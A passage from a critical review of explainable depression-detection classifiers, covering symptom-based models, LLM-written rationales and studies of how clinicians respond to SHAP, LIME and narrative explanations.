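A more recent test by Boulila and colleagues does include a control. They used Integrated Gradients to find the words that mattered to each of their three transformers, then deleted five words at a time. The test included 98 posts that the combined classifier got right although one of the three models was wrong. Deleting the words on which that model disagreed most with the other two made the decision wrong in 58% of these posts, compared with 12% for random words and 14% for words that all three models scored highly. This is good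 evidence that the words behind the disagreement affect the output. But the researchers chose words by their attributions and did not check whether those words described symptoms, so the test cannot replace DECK's edits.

### Moving to another dataset

A classifier that depends on how one dataset was built should do worse on another. Novikova and Shkaruta found that RoBERTa trained on the smaller tweet dataset had an F1 of 100% on held-out tweets from that dataset, 45% on the larger tweet dataset and 13% on the interviews.

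The perfect score probably reflects label leakage. The "not depressed" tweets in the smaller dataset were about Alzheimer's disease, cancer, heart attacks, Parkinson's disease and stroke, so the name of the illness may have been enough to separate the classes. The test set also had only 57 tweets.

The F1 of 13% on the interviews is weaker evidence of failed transfer than it appears, because RoBERTa trained on the interviews also had an F1 of 13%. The interview task is very hard in this form because each label describes a person, but the classifier sees only one utterance at a time. Elsewhere in the paper, the F1 for the same transfer is 24%. The drop was much smaller in the other direction between the tweet datasets, from 80% to 71%.

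Novikova and Shkaruta then tried to improve transfer by adding sentences to each classifier's training texts from the symptom tests it did worst on. F1 on the other datasets rose in all 14 comparisons. RoBERTa trained on the interviews gained the most, rising from 12% to 66% on the larger tweet collection. They take this as evidence that DECK identifies weaknesses that prevent the classifiers from generalising.

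The F1 scores do not support that conclusion, because F1 for the depressed class can be high for a classifier that labels everything as depressed. In the larger tweet collection, 1,303 of the 2,476 test tweets are labelled "depressed", so such a classifier would get

F1 = 2 × 1,303 / (2 × 1,303 + 1,173) = 68.96%

A classifier that labelled every text as depressed would get an F1 score of 45.89% on the interviews, where 1,994 of 6,697 test utterances have that label. The paper reports exactly this score for RoBERTa after retraining on the smaller tweet dataset with the DECK sentences, so the retrained model almost certainly did this.

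None of the ten retrained results on these two datasets is higher than the score for labelling everything as depressed. The other four results, on the smaller tweet dataset, range from 70% to 80%, against about 67% for that simple rule. This possible improvement is on 57 tweets, and it was statistically significant in only two of the four comparisons. AUC would have been a better measure of transfer, because any classifier that assigns every text the same probability scores 50%.

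## Classifiers that predict the symptoms themselves

A researcher who wants an explanation in terms of PHQ-9 symptoms can design the classifier to predict those symptoms first. One part of the classifier scores each post for symptoms such as sleep problems and low mood, and another part predicts depression from those scores. The symptom scores then serve as the explanation, so nobody has to match highlighted words to questionnaire items.

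### Nine detectors and one decision

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) built a clear version of this design. They had no training posts with PHQ-9 labels, so they made their own. For each item, they wrote 70 to 145 text patterns, such as "can't fall back to sleep", and searched for them in 127 mental health forums on Reddit and a collection of posts from elsewhere on Reddit. Matching posts became positive examples of the symptom unless a filter flagged them as probable false matches (e.g. "my sister can't sleep").

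The negative examples were chosen to stop a detector from reacting to single keywords. They included posts that contain "sleep" but match no pattern, positive examples of other symptoms, positive examples with "I" changed to "she" or with the pattern negated ("tired" became "never tired"), and neutral and cheerful tweets.

They trained one small neural network per symptom on these examples. Each network takes BERT's vectors for the tokens of a post and outputs a score for its symptom. They kept BERT's weights fixed because fine-tuning them had not helped on new datasets in a pilot study.

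A user with 400 posts then becomes a table with 400 rows and nine columns. A second network, trained on users labelled depressed or not depressed, processes this table in time order, two to six consecutive posts at a time, and classifies the user. Nguyen and colleagues froze the nine detectors during this stage. Otherwise, training could turn the "sleep" detector into a detector of anything that separates the two groups of users. Something like that may have happened in Zirikly and Dredze's multi-task network, whose nine symptom outputs all resembled its depression output.

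For comparison, they built a stricter model and several looser ones. The stricter model uses no neural network. It counts pattern matches and classifies a user as depressed if the count exceeds a threshold. One looser model passes on each detector's internal vector instead of a single score. Another, PHQ9Plus, adds a tenth output that can learn any signal in the data. The unconstrained model leaves out the symptoms and classifies users directly from BERT's vectors.

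### Results on other datasets

Each model was trained on one of three Reddit datasets and tested on another to see whether it still worked. The first dataset, from Yates and colleagues, has users who said they had been diagnosed with depression. The second, eRisk, has 214 such users and 1,493 controls. The third has members of r/depression, with people who posted in r/AskReddit for comparison.

| Trained on → tested on | F1, pattern count | F1, symptom scores | F1, unconstrained | AUC, symptom scores | AUC, unconstrained |
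|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members → eRisk | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Forum members → Yates | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Yates → eRisk | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Yates → forum members | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| eRisk → Yates | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| eRisk → forum members | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Using symptoms helps most with the worst training data. An unconstrained model trained on the forum dataset can learn to tell r/depression from r/AskReddit, and it does poorly on Yates and colleagues' users. The symptom model is less able to use that shortcut. In the other rows, the two models often perform similarly. The version of the symptom model that passes on vectors did better, with a significantly higher F1 than the unconstrained model in five of the six transfers and no losses.

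The first row exaggerates the benefit of the symptom scores. Both models rank eRisk users about equally well, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84, but their F1 scores are 0.41 and 0.15. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the decision threshold at a probability of 0.5 because they could not tune it fairly on new data, and that threshold suited the unconstrained model badly. Across the six transfers, the symptom scores raise AUC by only about 0.03 on average.

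Counting patterns also holds up well, with an average F1 of 0.39 across the six transfers, against 0.43 for the symptom scores and 0.36 for the unconstrained model. Much of the gain over the unconstrained model therefore comes from the hand-written patterns, not only from the neural networks trained on them.

The constraint lowered performance when the training and test users came from the same dataset. The unconstrained model scored 0.82, 0.71 and 0.53, while the symptom-based model scored 0.64, 0.54 and 0.47. A developer who tests only on held-out users from the same dataset would pick the unconstrained model.

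### What the symptom scores measure

Nguyen and colleagues checked each detector on about 100 hand-labelled posts, chosen because they contained related keywords. They also removed each symptom from the depression model and measured the fall in F1. The third column below gives the F1 of a rule that marks every post as positive, calculated from the number of positive and negative posts in each test. This assumes that the published F1 is for the positive class, as it is elsewhere in the paper.

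| Symptom | Detector's F1 | F1 if every post is marked positive | Fall in depression F1 without the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Lost interest | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Fatigue | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Low mood | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Self-esteem | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Eating | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
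| Sleep | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The detector for lost interest is the least accurate of the nine, but removing it hurts the depression model as much as removing the fatigue detector, and only removing the self-harm detector hurts it more. Its score therefore helps identify who is depressed, though much of the useful information in it may have little to do with lost interest. That information may instead reflect the general tone of the mental health forum that supplied most of the useful training posts. Leaving out the forum posts lowered the detectors' average F1 by 0.23, while leaving out the other Reddit posts lowered it by 0.02.

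Nguyen and colleagues also found that detectors responded to symptom-like phrases about something specific, such as "I completely lost my interest in him". A clinician who saw only "lost interest: high" could not tell that the phrase was about one person.

The last column is a poor guide to how much each symptom matters. The nine falls add up to 0.85, which is more than the F1 of any model that uses only the nine symptoms, so they can't be separate shares of such a model's performance. If the researchers did not retrain the depression model after each removal, part of each fall may also come from the model reacting to incomplete input, as with masked text. The small value for sleep could mean that sleep problems usually occur in posts that already score high on fatigue or mood.

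### Prototypes and attention blocks

ProtoDep, described in *They Look Like Each Other* (Mahdavinejad, Monadjemi and colleagues, 2024), measures how similar a user's tweets are to vectors, called prototypes, that represent each PHQ-9 symptom. GPT-4 wrote examples of each symptom, and the symptom's seven prototypes started as slight variations on the average of those examples' vectors. Training then moved the prototypes closer to real tweets. ProtoDep averages the similarities for each symptom, and a final weighted sum combines the nine averages with the user's similarity to learned prototypes of depressed and non-depressed users.

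ProtoDep's mean F1 on five Twitter datasets was 0.944, compared with 0.972 for the best earlier model. The later version, *Towards Explainable Depression Detection* (Mahdavinejad, Adibi and colleagues, 2025), also reports 94%. A variant with a different training objective reached 0.990, but its prototypes no longer represented the symptoms. A high F1 is therefore no evidence that the model's "symptom" scores represent symptoms.

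Two features of the design weaken the explanation further. During training, ProtoDep assigns every tweet to its nearest symptom, with no option for "none", so even a tweet about football counts towards a symptom. ProtoDep also bases its decision on similarity to prototype users, which need not depend on symptoms. The data may leak the label too, since the control users had never tweeted a word containing "depress", while the depressed users had announced a diagnosis.

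ProtoDep gave the most weight to fatigue and lost interest, and less to sleep and concentration. Nguyen and colleagues' removal test produced a broadly similar order on Reddit data, which modestly supports both results.

Mahdavinejad and colleagues also tested the attention weights inside ProtoDep and found no significant association between the tweets with high attention and the tweets crucial to the classification.

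That result is a problem for PSAT, whose explanations come from attention. *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) describes PSAT, a BERT-style model with nine added attention blocks, one per PHQ-9 question. Each block relates the words of a post to phrases about its question, rather than to one another. The phrases come from a PHQ-9 vocabulary that the researchers extended with about 4,700 phrases from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms. The classifier receives the combined output of the nine blocks, and a reader can look up which words got high weights in, say, the sleep block.

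PSAT had an F1 of 61.6% on the PRIMATE posts, against 56.4% for the next best model and 55.4% for BERT. On users from eRisk the margin was smaller, 59.3% to 58.2%. A psychology intern later rejected most of the checked PRIMATE labels for lost interest, so PSAT's score on that dataset may partly reflect agreement with wrong labels.

Dalal and colleagues argue that the questionnaire is causal in the model's reasoning. The classifier does depend on the nine blocks, but training adjusts them all together, without a freezing step like the one Nguyen and colleagues used. A block that starts with sleep vocabulary could therefore end up passing on other information.

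Average Knowledge Capture, the paper's measure of explanation quality, compares the highlighted words with the PHQ-9 vocabulary. PSAT scored highest, with 21.5 on PRIMATE against 19.6 for the next-best model. But PSAT takes in that vocabulary, so it should do well on this measure whether or not the words drove its decisions. The printed formula also appears to contain an error. It multiplies each cosine similarity by its own logarithm, which gives zero for a perfect match and a negative number for a partial one, yet all the published scores are positive.

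PSAT's written explanations come from GPT-3.5, which takes no part in the classification. It receives the post and the highlighted concepts and writes a paragraph about them.

### Predicting a clinician's ratings

A symptom model can learn from clinical ratings instead of text patterns. In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) used the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), in which an interviewer asks about ten symptoms and rates each from 0 to 6. They recorded 65 interviews with 44 patients in German or Swiss German. To even out the distribution of scores, they added 61 synthetic interviews they had written themselves or produced with ChatGPT and then edited.

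They cut every interview into segments, one per symptom, and fine-tuned a German BERT with nine outputs to predict the interviewer's rating of each symptom from the matching segment. They left out "apparent sadness", which depends on facial expression and posture. The model therefore rates sleep from the patient's answer to a question about sleep, and nobody has to guess which words refer to which symptom. The answers also cover severity and duration, which posts usually omit.

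Predictions were off by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average, depending on the symptom, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 points for always predicting the mean rating. The model matched the rating exactly in 35% to 49% of cases and came within one point in 79% to 88%, which the paper's abstract reports as accuracy. The within-one-point result is good, but a program that always answered 3 would achieve about 43% if the ratings were evenly spread.

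The figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers interviewed 21 patients twice, and one interview could be in the training data while the other was in the test data. Weber and colleagues argue that this overlap has little effect because the interviews took place weeks apart and concern symptoms rather than personal stories. The test data also included synthetic interviews.

The approach may not carry over to posts. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes the language of clinical assessments from everyday language, which often contains little explicit discussion of symptoms. Even in an interview, a predicted sleep score of 4 does not show which part of the answer produced it.

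### Language models that write the reason

A generative model can identify a symptom and explain the label in words. In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) trained models to detect whether a post shows any symptom from the Beck Depression Inventory and to quote the sentences that show it. In one design, a single model generates both the label and the quotation. In the other, a classifier such as BERT assigns the label and a separate text generator, T5, produces the quotation.

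Both designs had F1 scores of about 0.95 on a mixture of two datasets. The ROUGE overlap between the quotations and the experts' marks was 0.57 for the best single model and 0.54 for BERT with T5. On the smaller dataset alone, BERT with T5 did better, at 0.75 against 0.62.

T5 learned to quote from sentences that people had marked, and it receives only the post, so it would produce the same quotation whether BERT had relied on the symptom, the word "therapist" or unusual punctuation. Such a pair can still match the experts better than a single model does, which is strong evidence that overlap with expert marks cannot show why a classifier made its decision.

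Two psychologists and a speech therapist judged 209 of the single model's quotations and found 68% relevant on average. They unanimously accepted 86 and unanimously rejected 25. The quotations were also less robust than the labels. When the single model was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its F1 was still 0.87, but the overlap fell to 0.31.

Longer written reasons are harder to score. The *ReDSM5* baseline prompted the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write rationales in the style of the psychologist's. Their similarity to the psychologist's rationales averaged 0.78, above the researchers' 0.75 cut-off for a near-paraphrase. Rationales about the same symptom share much of their vocabulary, so it would help to compare this figure with the similarity between the psychologist's own rationales for different posts. A second language model, used as a judge, scored Gemma's rationales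 0.62 out of 1. The evaluation scored the rationales separately from any classification decision, so it did not test whether they explain one.

*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* compared three commercial models on 1,017 posts that mental health professionals had marked.

| Model and prompt | Recall of marked passages | Symptom F1 | Coherence (out of 5) |
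|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.93 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.95 |

The measure that the paper calls faithfulness is actually plausibility, because it checks whether an explanation contains the passages that experts marked. Longer explanations are more likely to include those passages, and the researchers noticed that explanations written without examples were often longer. GPT-4.1 judged the coherence of every model's explanations, including its own, and gave nearly all of them full marks. The symptom scores are the most informative. Even the best model, Gemini, made many errors when naming the symptoms in posts that averaged only 91 words.

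### Results from 2026

Identifying the right symptom remains difficult for small models. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) gave a larger model up to 15 positive and 15 negative example sentences for each symptom in the Beck Depression Inventory and had it write a short guideline on what counts as evidence. Eight smaller models then applied the guidelines. The best weighted F1 was 0.389, compared with 0.267 when the same model had only the symptom's definition.

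That is far below the 0.95 from 2024, mainly because the task is harder. The earlier models had to separate posts showing any symptom from random control sentences. These had to identify which of 21 symptoms a sentence expresses, and many of their negative sentences were about a different symptom. Scores ranged from 0.71 for crying to 0 for loss of energy, which people describe in much the same words as tiredness. An expert can read and correct the guidelines without retraining anything, which is an advantage over a neural symptom detector.

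Larger models are better at finding evidence, but the symptoms they list do not fully explain their predictions. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* tested Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B on two sets of 706 Reddit posts with severity labels. Of the passages that the two larger models quoted as evidence, 98% to 100% appeared word for word in the posts.

In the most relevant experiment, each model wrote one line per PHQ-9 symptom and then chose a severity label. On the posts from depression forums, the models' own labels missed 13 to 19 of the 50 severe cases. The researcher then applied a fixed rule to the same lines, counting a post as severe if it had at least five symptoms. This rule missed 37 to 44 of the 50, so the models often answered "severe" after identifying fewer than five symptoms.

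The lists could still be accurate. A line marked only "present" leaves out how intense the symptom sounds, and the model can still use that intensity when it chooses a label. But a clinician who took the list as the reason for the label would be missing part of the reason, and couldn't tell from the list what was missing. Lists do have one practical benefit, since counting symptoms changed fewer labels than letting the model reason and choose its own. When the researcher repeated the test on the other set of posts, counting changed 21 and 29 of the 706 labels for the two larger models, compared with 105 and 132 when the model chose.

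Leaked cues can also affect these models' scores. The second set of posts came from a study of stress, and none of its forums was about depression. A simple classifier given only the forum's name, the stress label and the vote and comment counts agreed with the severity labels better than any of the three models did when prompted for a label directly. Its agreement was 0.33, against 0.22 to 0.30 for the models, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement.

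### What attribution still adds

Pattern counting is the only design here that doesn't need LIME or SHAP, because the matched phrases and the threshold fully explain its output, and anyone can check them by hand. The other designs replace one opaque output with several, which still need explaining.

Return to the invented post about insomnia, the band and the therapist. Suppose one detector gives it 0.8 for lost interest and another gives it 0.6 for sleep problems, and the depression model calculates

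log-odds = −2 + 3 × (lost interest) + 1 × (sleep)

The result is a log-odds of 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. Lost interest seems to have mattered most, since it adds 2.4 and sleep adds 0.6. A researcher could then run SHAP on each detector and multiply its word scores by the detector's weight, 3 or 1. The multiplication is exact because the formula is linear.

| Source | Added through lost interest | Added through sleep |
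|---|---|---|
| Detector's baseline (0.1 each) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "therapist" | 1.5 | 0 |
| "lost all interest" | 0.6 | 0 |
| "can't sleep" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.4 | 0.6 |

More than half of the contribution from the "lost interest" score comes from the word "therapist". A word-level explanation of an ordinary classifier would have shown the clinician that word. An explanation made only of symptom scores shows just the symptom's name, so it can be more misleading than a list of odd words.

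The multiplication would be only approximate for Nguyen and colleagues' model, because its second network combines scores from several posts non-linearly. To attribute that network's output to individual posts, they deleted each of a user's posts in turn and ranked the posts by how far the depression score fell. For the one user they describe, the top posts of the symptom model mentioned low self-esteem and wanting life to end, while the top posts of the unconstrained model were about lonely days and life after college.

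When a model writes reasons for its verdict, a researcher can first delete the sentences it quoted as evidence, run it again and check whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the post may contain other evidence for the same symptom, or the quotation may have had no effect. Replacing "therapist" with "accountant" tests whether the model relies on a cue missing from its written reasons. These edits take a few runs per post, whereas LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies would be slow and expensive with a large commercial model. LIME or SHAP is still worth using on a sample of posts, because it can point to words the researcher didn't already suspect.

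## How clinicians judge the explanations

Papers on depression classifiers often suggest that clinicians could use the highlighted words, but few researchers have shown clinicians the highlights and recorded their reactions. One of the more detailed attempts involved *CHiRPE*, a system that analyzes interview transcripts to identify young people at high risk of psychosis.

### Seven formats and 28 raters

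The developers had 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30. Interviewers had asked standard questions about 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. Software used these questions to split each transcript by symptom area, which links text to symptoms without a word list. A language model rewrote each piece as a short third-person summary, and a fine-tuned BERT-type model classified each summary as "at risk" or "healthy". Each transcript received the label given to most of its summaries.

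Accuracy was about 91%, but 84% of the transcripts came from people at risk, so labelling everyone "at risk" would have matched the 84% accuracy of BERT trained on undivided transcripts. Splitting the text accounted for most of the improvement. The summaries also cover the interviewer's questions, so follow-up questions could leak the label, as they do in DAIC-WOZ.

To explain a prediction, the developers averaged the SHAP scores within each symptom area and drew one bar per area. In training, they apparently gave each summary its participant's label, even when the participant had denied the symptom it covered. A long bar for suspiciousness therefore shows that the summary resembled those of at-risk participants, not how suspicious this person was.

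Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven explanation formats for interpretability in a ten-minute questionnaire. Five people also rated how well each format fitted their clinical reasoning.

| Format | Interpretability (28 raters, out of 5) | Fit with clinical reasoning (5 raters, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar plot of word scores | 2.18 | 2.0 |
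| Heatmap of the text | 2.50 | 2.4 |
| Bar plot of symptom areas | 3.71 | 4.2 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 4.25 | 5.4 |
| One narrative | 4.08 | 5.8 |
| Symptom plot with one narrative | 4.32 | 6.0 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 | 6.0 |

The clinicians disliked the word plot and the heatmap, which are the standard SHAP displays. All four formats that contain sentences scored significantly higher. Those four did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not establish that a graph with a narrative is the best choice.

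The highest-scoring sentence, which SHAP selected from the summary the classifier read, deserves more attention than its developers give it. Another language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the narratives. It was given an excerpt and the name of a symptom and had to describe that symptom for a clinician. It would have written an equally fluent paragraph if SHAP had picked the wrong excerpt. In an automatic check, 6.76% of the narratives' statements contradicted their source, but the check compared them with the text, not with the classifier's behaviour.

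The raters could not have noticed such a failure, because the questionnaire asked whether they understood why the system had made its decision, and a wrong explanation can be understandable. *PIFU*, a framework for having psychologists and psychiatrists rate explanations of depression and anxiety predictions, excludes faithfulness from their task for this reason. The *CHiRPE* questionnaire also told its raters beforehand that the system was more than 90% accurate and called this "very exciting", which may have made them more generous.

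### Words, charts and familiar measurements

The ratings may depend more on whether an explanation uses sentences or charts than on what it contains. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported understanding and trusting Occlusion-1 more. Once the researchers controlled for format, only the text version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP chart, and they attribute the overall trend to a preference for text. All four top formats in *CHiRPE* contain sentences, and none of its formats presents the word scores in sentences, so its ratings cannot separate the effect of format from that of content.

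Clinicians outside mental health have viewed SHAP favorably. In a pilot study on heart disease data, *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians each reviewed three cases. They gave SHAP's global plots 4.5 out of 5 and LIME's explanations 3.1. One comment described LIME as too technical for routine use. Most of the cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview.

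The likely reason is that a measurement such as cholesterol already has a clinical meaning, while a word such as "can't" does not. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies and their plots differ, but it fits the finding that symptom areas were rated higher than words.

### Explanations of depression predictions

Studies that put explained depression predictions in front of people are small or test something other than word scores.

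Feng and Chaspari (2024) recruited ten graduate students, six of them in clinical psychology, for *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*. Each listened to four DAIC-WOZ interviews. Three participants had only the audio and subtitles, three also saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the speaker was depressed, and four saw that estimate along with the utterances and parts of the sound spectrum that contributed most to it. More explanation increased trust, but it also made the system seem more complex.

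The trust result comes from comparing four people with three. The classifier's output also matched the PHQ-8 score for all four interviews, although its F1 on the full evaluation set was only 0.65. Participants never saw a wrong prediction, so the study can't show whether their extra trust was deserved.

Bottesch, Terhorst and Förster (2025), in *Unlocking Empowerment*, ran a much larger experiment with 409 lay users of a mental health app. The app predicted depression risk for a hypothetical person from phone data and self-reports on things like sleep and social contact. One group saw only the prediction, another also saw LIME scores, and a third saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the inputs would have to change for the prediction to change. The researchers highlight significant gains from the counterfactuals in willingness to use the app and in a sense of control over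 one's mental health.

A counterfactual about sleep gives the user something to work on. A counterfactual about a post might show that the prediction would change without the word "worthless", but deleting the word would not make the writer feel better. Replacing "therapist" with "accountant" is also a counterfactual, but it mainly helps the person checking the classifier.

Psychiatrists have also reviewed written explanations. *DepressLLM* (2025), which presents a language model that detects depression in personal narratives, gave two board-certified psychiatrists 16 cases in which the model was at least 95% confident but disagreed with the PHQ-9 score. Both psychiatrists sided with the model in 12 cases and disagreed with each other in the other four.

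The PHQ-9 scores may have been misleading, since people can misreport their symptoms and scores near the cut-off are unreliable. But the psychiatrists also saw the model's explanations, and a persuasive paragraph could have influenced their judgement. Having a second pair of psychiatrists assess the same narratives without predictions or explanations would have helped to tell these possibilities apart.

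### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most relevant experiment on clinicians' decisions is about treating depression, not detecting it. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five patients without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong.

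Five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. The table shows their averages with advice, grouped by the explanation that came with it.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a sentence saying the advice was based on diagnostic codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
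| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did not do significantly better with correct recommendations than when working alone, whether or not the recommendations included an explanation. Wrong recommendations lowered the average, and the largest fall, from 0.357 to 0.262, occurred when the explanation was a list of four features, the format closest to a list of top words from LIME or SHAP.

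The experiment is good evidence that a feature list does not protect clinicians from a wrong recommendation. It is much weaker evidence that the list makes things worse, because the confidence interval overlaps heavily with the one for the fair comparison, the same wrong recommendation without an explanation (0.298). The patients were also hypothetical, and Jacobs and colleagues recruited the clinicians through social media over two days.

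The clinicians' self-reports were a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. Their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 both without advice and with a wrong recommendation backed by four features. They also rated that wrong advice as about as helpful as correct advice. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendations 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all, but accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose. Ratings like those in *CHiRPE* therefore can't replace a test of clinicians' decisions.

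McCradden (2021) argues in *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter responding to the experiment, that clinicians most need to be able to recognise and reject wrong predictions, and that explainability may not live up to its ethical ideal.

Results from other areas of medicine mostly agree. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop combines the effect of the biased predictions with any effect of the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations themselves did harm.

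A fluent written explanation can be riskier than a chart, at least for people without medical training. Orson Xu's team tested nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians on images of skin conditions, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% if a language model explained the prediction and by 14.6% if they saw the prediction alone. Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% without them, but the difference was not significant. The explanations also brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

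The results for laypeople matter for any depression app that shows its reasons to the person it has just classified.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is directly relevant to the narratives that clinicians liked in *CHiRPE*. People relied on predictions more when a language model explained them, but people's decisions were no more accurate on average, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling which to trust.

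Step-by-step reasoning did help physicians in a radiology study from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians diagnoses from a language model in several formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% over a diagnosis without an explanation (p = 0.040) and by 9.7% over a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

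A physician can compare each step of such reasoning with the scan, which may be why it helped. A reader can likewise check "the patient reports sleeping three hours a night" against the transcript. Nobody can check a SHAP score of 0.38 for "worthless" by reading the post, because the score describes the classifier. A clinician who disagrees with the score cannot tell whether the classifier or the explanation is wrong.

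In the skin study, people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. An earlier study of sepsis avoided this problem by having physicians rank the key features before they saw LIME's. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that the physicians agreed with the model's prediction in 87% of cases, and that their key features and LIME's had at least two in common in 69%. A depression study could easily do the same by asking clinicians to mark a transcript before showing them the highlights.

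### Who the explanations are for

Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) argue in *From Explainability to Action* that LIME and SHAP scores need translating for clinicians, because a psychiatrist has no time to interpret raw data in a 15-minute consultation. They propose giving the scores to a language model, together with diagnostic guidelines and the patient's history. The model would write a short summary of what the classifier found, the evidence for it and how confident the classifier was. Preiss and Chen had already built a simple version for suicide risk, in which Mistral-7B turned the phrases that SHAP selected into a written summary.

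Clinicians seem to prefer scores translated into clinical terms. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before and after seeing an AI's advice. They accepted the advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or no explanation. But accepting advice only helps when the advice is right, and the reliance experiments suggest that acceptance also rises when it is wrong.

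Kandala and colleagues acknowledge that language models can hallucinate and write unfaithful explanations. A harder problem is that even a competent translation of the scores into clinical language could hide the most important finding. In the invented post, the classifier relies on "therapist", but a language model given the DSM-5 criteria would look for symptoms and quite possibly write about the sleeplessness and lost interest instead. The clinician would then have a reassuring explanation and no sign of the fault, which the word plot would have shown. Kandala and colleagues also assume that the scores are faithful to the classifier, and deletion tests only partly support that.

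Joyce and colleagues want psychiatric models that people can understand without a separate explanation. They recommend treating an opaque model and its SHAP values as an exploratory analysis to find which inputs matter. Researchers would then build a transparent model from those inputs alone. Joyce and colleagues concede that choosing the inputs and fitting the model on the same data is circular, but answer that the new model has to be shown to work on new patients anyway.

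Free text is difficult for this approach because the raw inputs are thousands of words. Joyce and colleagues would allow an opaque component to turn such data into a few meaningful quantities, as long as a simple model makes the final prediction from them. Nine symptom detectors feeding a weighted sum would fit. The clinician could then see how each symptom affected the result, and change one symptom's score to see how the result changes. But any fault in a detector, such as a reliance on the word "therapist", would carry through to the result.

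Other researchers reserve attribution for the people who build the classifier. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to check whether text, facial behaviour or audio dominated its models' predictions. The researchers explicitly declined to present the results as reasons for the final system's decisions, because different models made those decisions. This limited use avoids most objections to word scores, since a developer can test a suspicious score directly.

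The survey of clinical evaluations describes a study in which 112 clinicians and developers tried a system that displayed SHAP values. The developers cared about understanding the model, while the clinicians wanted its explanations to be clinically plausible. Changing a display to satisfy clinicians could therefore remove the implausible words that developers need to see.

Most specialists do not yet use these methods for auditing. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language software, including one who had applied explanation methods to depression detection. Several wanted to debug their models, but the most common aim was to justify predictions to users and win their trust. Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals.

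Developers can't do the audit alone either. One difficulty that came up in the interviews was an engineer having to interpret explanations of decisions about medical texts without medical knowledge. A clinician is better placed to question a medical term such as "episode" in an explanation, and could suggest testing the classifier on people who have never had a diagnosis.
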